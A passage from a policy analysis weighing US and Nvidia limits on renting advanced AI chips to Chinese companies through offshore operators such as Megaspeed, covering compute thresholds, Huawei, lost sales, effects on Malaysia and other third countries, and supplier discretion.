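Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered about 18,000 Blackwell chips and 52,000 H100s and H200s, which together have the computing power of about 97,000 H200s. If IAPS's baseline covers only chips in China, this one operator's orders equaled at least 27% of it. Suppliers may not have filled every order, but the comparison suggests that offshore rental is large enough to matter.

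The US government could undo the effect of a rental limit by licensing enough chip sales to China. The full 890,000 H200s would provide about nine times as much computing power as Megaspeed's orders.

If China lifted its import restrictions and the US granted the licenses, Chinese companies could buy more chips directly, and rental limits would matter much less. So far Beijing has helped to prevent this. In *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia H200 Chips*, Liu cited two people who said the government would let some of the largest AI companies buy a small number to ease a shortage. Tom's Hardware likewise reports that China allowed orders only for specific institutions and uses.

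Tang and Tran warn that stricter cloud rules could also push developers to buy hardware instead of renting it, including on the black market. Smuggling would probably replace only part of the lost rental, because smuggled B300 servers cost several times the normal price. But the US can no longer monitor chips once they have been smuggled into China.

For now, the fourth premise is probably true of the US rule, at least for the most advanced chips. It is much less clearly true of Nvidia's 49% limit, because Chinese tenants can move to another operator.

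### Chips that an operator can switch off

One argument against limits is that rental is safer than alternatives such as selling chips to China. IAPS opposes H200 sales there partly because exporters cannot check where the chips go, who uses them or what for. Opponents of rental limits can reply that if the same chips are in Malaysia, an inspector can count them, and the operator can record who logs in and cut off suspicious customers.

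This control comes too late if a customer has already downloaded a finished model. The operator may also have little reason to use it if one Chinese company provides most of its revenue.

Monitoring what customers do with the chips is harder than cutting those customers off. Members of Tang and Tran's working group were wary of monitoring because a customer can divide its work between several accounts or hide behind intermediaries. To detect this, cloud companies would have to compare payments, login times and patterns of use across many customers, most of them ordinary researchers and businesses.

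The argument is strong against a policy that allows chip sales to China but forbids renting the same chips to Chinese companies elsewhere. US policy comes close to this for the H200, since BIS reviews both kinds of license application case by case. The argument is weaker for Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally buy, so the lawful alternative to monitored rental is no access rather than unmonitored ownership.

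Tang and Tran describe a compromise their working group discussed, a "tiered cloud". Regulators would tightly restrict rental of the most advanced systems, such as those with Blackwell chips, but leave access to older hardware and routine work more open. The remote access rule adds up computing power across all the chips it covers without making this distinction, so 2,404 old A100s exceed the threshold, as do about 200 B300s.

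### Whether limits help Huawei

Nvidia, which would profit from looser export controls, argues that Chinese customers who cannot get its chips will turn to Chinese suppliers. On this view, the controls give Huawei money and experience that it will use to compete with American companies around the world. In 2025 Nvidia warned investors that it might be "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market (Fortune, 2025).

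Supporters of controls reply that Beijing wants its companies to leave Nvidia whatever Washington does. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, after several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Tang and Tran found no sign that permission to buy H200s was changing China's plan to build its own AI industry. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%.

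That reply applies better to chip sales than to rental. Chinese regulators can block an import, but a Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia imports nothing. It keeps writing software for Nvidia's CUDA platform even while Beijing promotes Huawei at home. Rental may therefore preserve more American influence than licensed sales do, so limiting rental may give up more of that influence than limiting sales would.

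Tang and Tran are also uneasy about this. They argue that controls are effective because China depends on American technology, but that controls can shorten the period of dependence. Still, the US gains little from that dependence if it is never willing to cut off access.

Huawei may not gain much in the short run because it already struggles to make enough chips, and new factories take time to build. Tom's Hardware puts Chinese AI chips five to ten years behind Nvidia's and AMD's. That seems too pessimistic for inference, since DeepSeek already serves a current model on Huawei's Ascend 950. Over several years, a guaranteed group of customers could help Huawei a great deal. The objection is therefore weak as a prediction for 2027 but stronger for the early 2030s.

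### Lost sales and influence

Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that China could be a $50 billion market for Nvidia that year if the company could offer competitive products there (Axios, *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China*, 2025). He thought the market could grow by 50% a year, which would take it to $112.5 billion in 2027. These figures are for sales in China, whereas a limit on rental affects sales to operators elsewhere, for which no similar estimate seems to exist.

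As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little by turning an operator away, because another customer will buy the chips. In November 2026 the company still said demand far exceeded supply. If supply caught up, Nvidia would lose more, because it would have no other buyer for some of the chips. American cloud companies would also lose rental income.

The government and Nvidia both want American technology to be sold widely, but they disagree about whether Chinese companies should be among the customers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the remote access rule, it said it was committed to promoting "global adoption" for legitimate commercial purposes.

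Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report, takes a position between the two sides. He argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Lost revenue could reduce that investment, because chip companies pay for much of their research out of sales. But while Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a limit on rental is unlikely to force it to cut research.

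### Harm to friendly countries

Much of the cost of a rental limit falls on companies that are neither American nor Chinese, such as an operator in Johor with a bank loan and an empty data center. Many of these companies had not knowingly broken any rule. Supporters of a limit can answer that the companies took a risk they could have foreseen, since the House first passed a bill on remote access in September 2024.

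Under the Trump administration, BIS criticized the Biden-era AI diffusion rule for giving some trading partners "second-tier" status, according to *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. But eighteen months later, BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer was American-owned.

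The new rule singles out far fewer countries, and the Megaspeed case gives the government a reason to worry about Southeast Asia. The rule's exemption for American-owned companies is harder to justify. US prosecutors can reach an American operator more easily than a Malaysian one, but a shell company could deceive either. The exemption also gives American operators an advantage over local competitors.

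American Action Forum also warns that foreign suppliers can replace American ones when only the US restricts exports. This is less of a concern for AI chips than for many other products, because American companies design nearly all AI chips. An operator that cannot get chips from Nvidia or AMD has few alternatives outside China.

Chinese officials say the limits are discriminatory and interfere in trade between China and other countries. Beijing's own ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers weakens the complaint about discrimination. The complaint about interference is stronger, because the US is restricting what a Malaysian company may do in Malaysia for a Chinese customer.

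### What a 49% limit achieves

The case for limits is about how much computing power Chinese developers can use, but a 49% limit does not cap that amount. For example, three operators outside the United States might each have one data center full of H100s. A specialist has 20,000 chips and rents all of them to Chinese companies. A medium-sized operator with 50,000 chips and a large one with 500,000 each rent 10,000 to Chinese companies. In total, Chinese companies use 40,000 chips.

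| Policy | Most chips that Chinese tenants may rent | Chips they get if they want 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 570,000 | 40,000 |
| 49% of each operator's chips | 279,300 | 40,000 |
| US threshold, if BIS grants no licenses | 2,271 | 2,271 |
| Full ban | 0 | 0 |

Under the 49% limit, the specialist has to move out tenants who rent 10,200 chips. The medium-sized operator could take all of them without exceeding its own limit, although it might have to wait for other leases to end. If both of the other operators refused to take more Chinese business, Chinese tenants would be left with 29,800 chips, about a quarter fewer than before. Soon after the news of Nvidia's limit, Downing wrote that renting abroad was becoming less available as a way to get Nvidia's chips. In this example, that happens only if the larger operators can't or won't take the displaced tenants.

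The limit is better at keeping operators from depending on Chinese customers. A front company set up to buy chips for one Chinese client would exceed the limit unless it found or invented enough other customers. This would make it harder to repeat an arrangement like the one between Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary. An operator with other customers can also afford to cut off a Chinese tenant that breaks the rules.

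The Johor neocloud from earlier shows how much this could help. With 80% of its chips rented to one Chinese company, it would lose as much as its own $106 million investment within about ten months of that tenant leaving. If Chinese companies had rented 49% of the chips, it would lose this much after they left, in millions of dollars a year:

156 (rent) − 134 (loan) − 27 (lease) − 20 (staff) − 10 (electricity) = −35

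A cloud partner at Nvidia's 49% limit could last about three years after losing its Chinese tenants, which is probably enough time to find new ones. To break even without replacing them, it would have to keep the Chinese share of its business below about 37%. The 49% limit is therefore somewhat too high to make such a partner fully independent of Chinese tenants, but it is much safer than no limit.

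A fixed ceiling restricts training more directly because it limits the size of the cluster a developer can use. Its main weakness is that a customer can divide its work among several clusters. Some members of Tang and Tran's working group thought that if a developer could split a job across about ten clusters, regulators would need a threshold ten times lower. A tenth of the US threshold is about 76 H100s, which would affect many university laboratories and small companies. BIS reduced the problem by counting linked data centers together and choosing a threshold far below the size of the largest training runs. Even so, ten unlinked sites just below the threshold would have 7,570 H100s in total. If a developer could make the sites work together efficiently, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a year.

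A full ban is the easiest policy to explain, since nobody has to calculate a percentage or add up computing power. That may be why some sellers of Nvidia's chips adopted one for new capacity, as Stan reports. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcoming the rule by saying that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". A ban would fit those words better than the rule does, since the rule allows small rentals and lets BIS license large ones. But a ban would end harmless projects along with dangerous ones. It would also give Chinese companies the strongest reason to use shell companies or smugglers, and the US would lose whatever it can learn from watching lawful rentals.

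If the aim is to slow the training of advanced Chinese models, the fixed ceiling has the strongest case of the four. The 49% limit makes more sense as a check on operators, for which Nvidia could also have used a lower percentage or a cap on any single customer's share.

### Whether a supplier should decide

One argument for having a supplier set such a limit, rather than the government, is that a supplier can act quickly. Nvidia can refuse an order without waiting for two government departments to settle a dispute. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, while BIS did not add the company to its Entity List until November 2026, 17 months later. ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations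 with China.

Nvidia moved faster than the government in the Megaspeed case, but the government's attention probably gave it much of the reason to act. It acted only a month after US investigators had asked for its sales records, and by then Megaspeed had already become its largest customer in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department also supported Nvidia's stricter vetting of Asian buyers in July 2026.

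One argument against letting a supplier decide is that it is unfair to operators. An operator can read the remote access rule, comment on it and apply for a license, but Nvidia has not published the text of its limit, and there is no known way to appeal if a salesperson decides that an operator has too many Chinese customers. Mao Ning, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, touched on this when she called for a "transparent" business environment, though her government often doesn't publish its own guidance to Chinese chip buyers either.

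Nvidia also has a financial interest in where the limit is set. It earns money on every chip that an operator buys for a Chinese tenant, and it has invested in some neoclouds that compete with the operators it might refuse. A 49% limit protects most of that chip revenue while letting Nvidia show Washington that it has acted. Nvidia may not have chosen the number for that reason, but a government agency would not have the same conflict of interest.

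Nvidia's defenders could argue that every company chooses its customers. This is a good argument for refusing to supply a suspected smuggler, and Nvidia's customer lists and site visits may give it information that BIS lacks. The argument is weaker when a company with most of the market decides how much computing power an entire country's businesses may rent. That decision trades national security against commercial gain, much of which goes to Nvidia.
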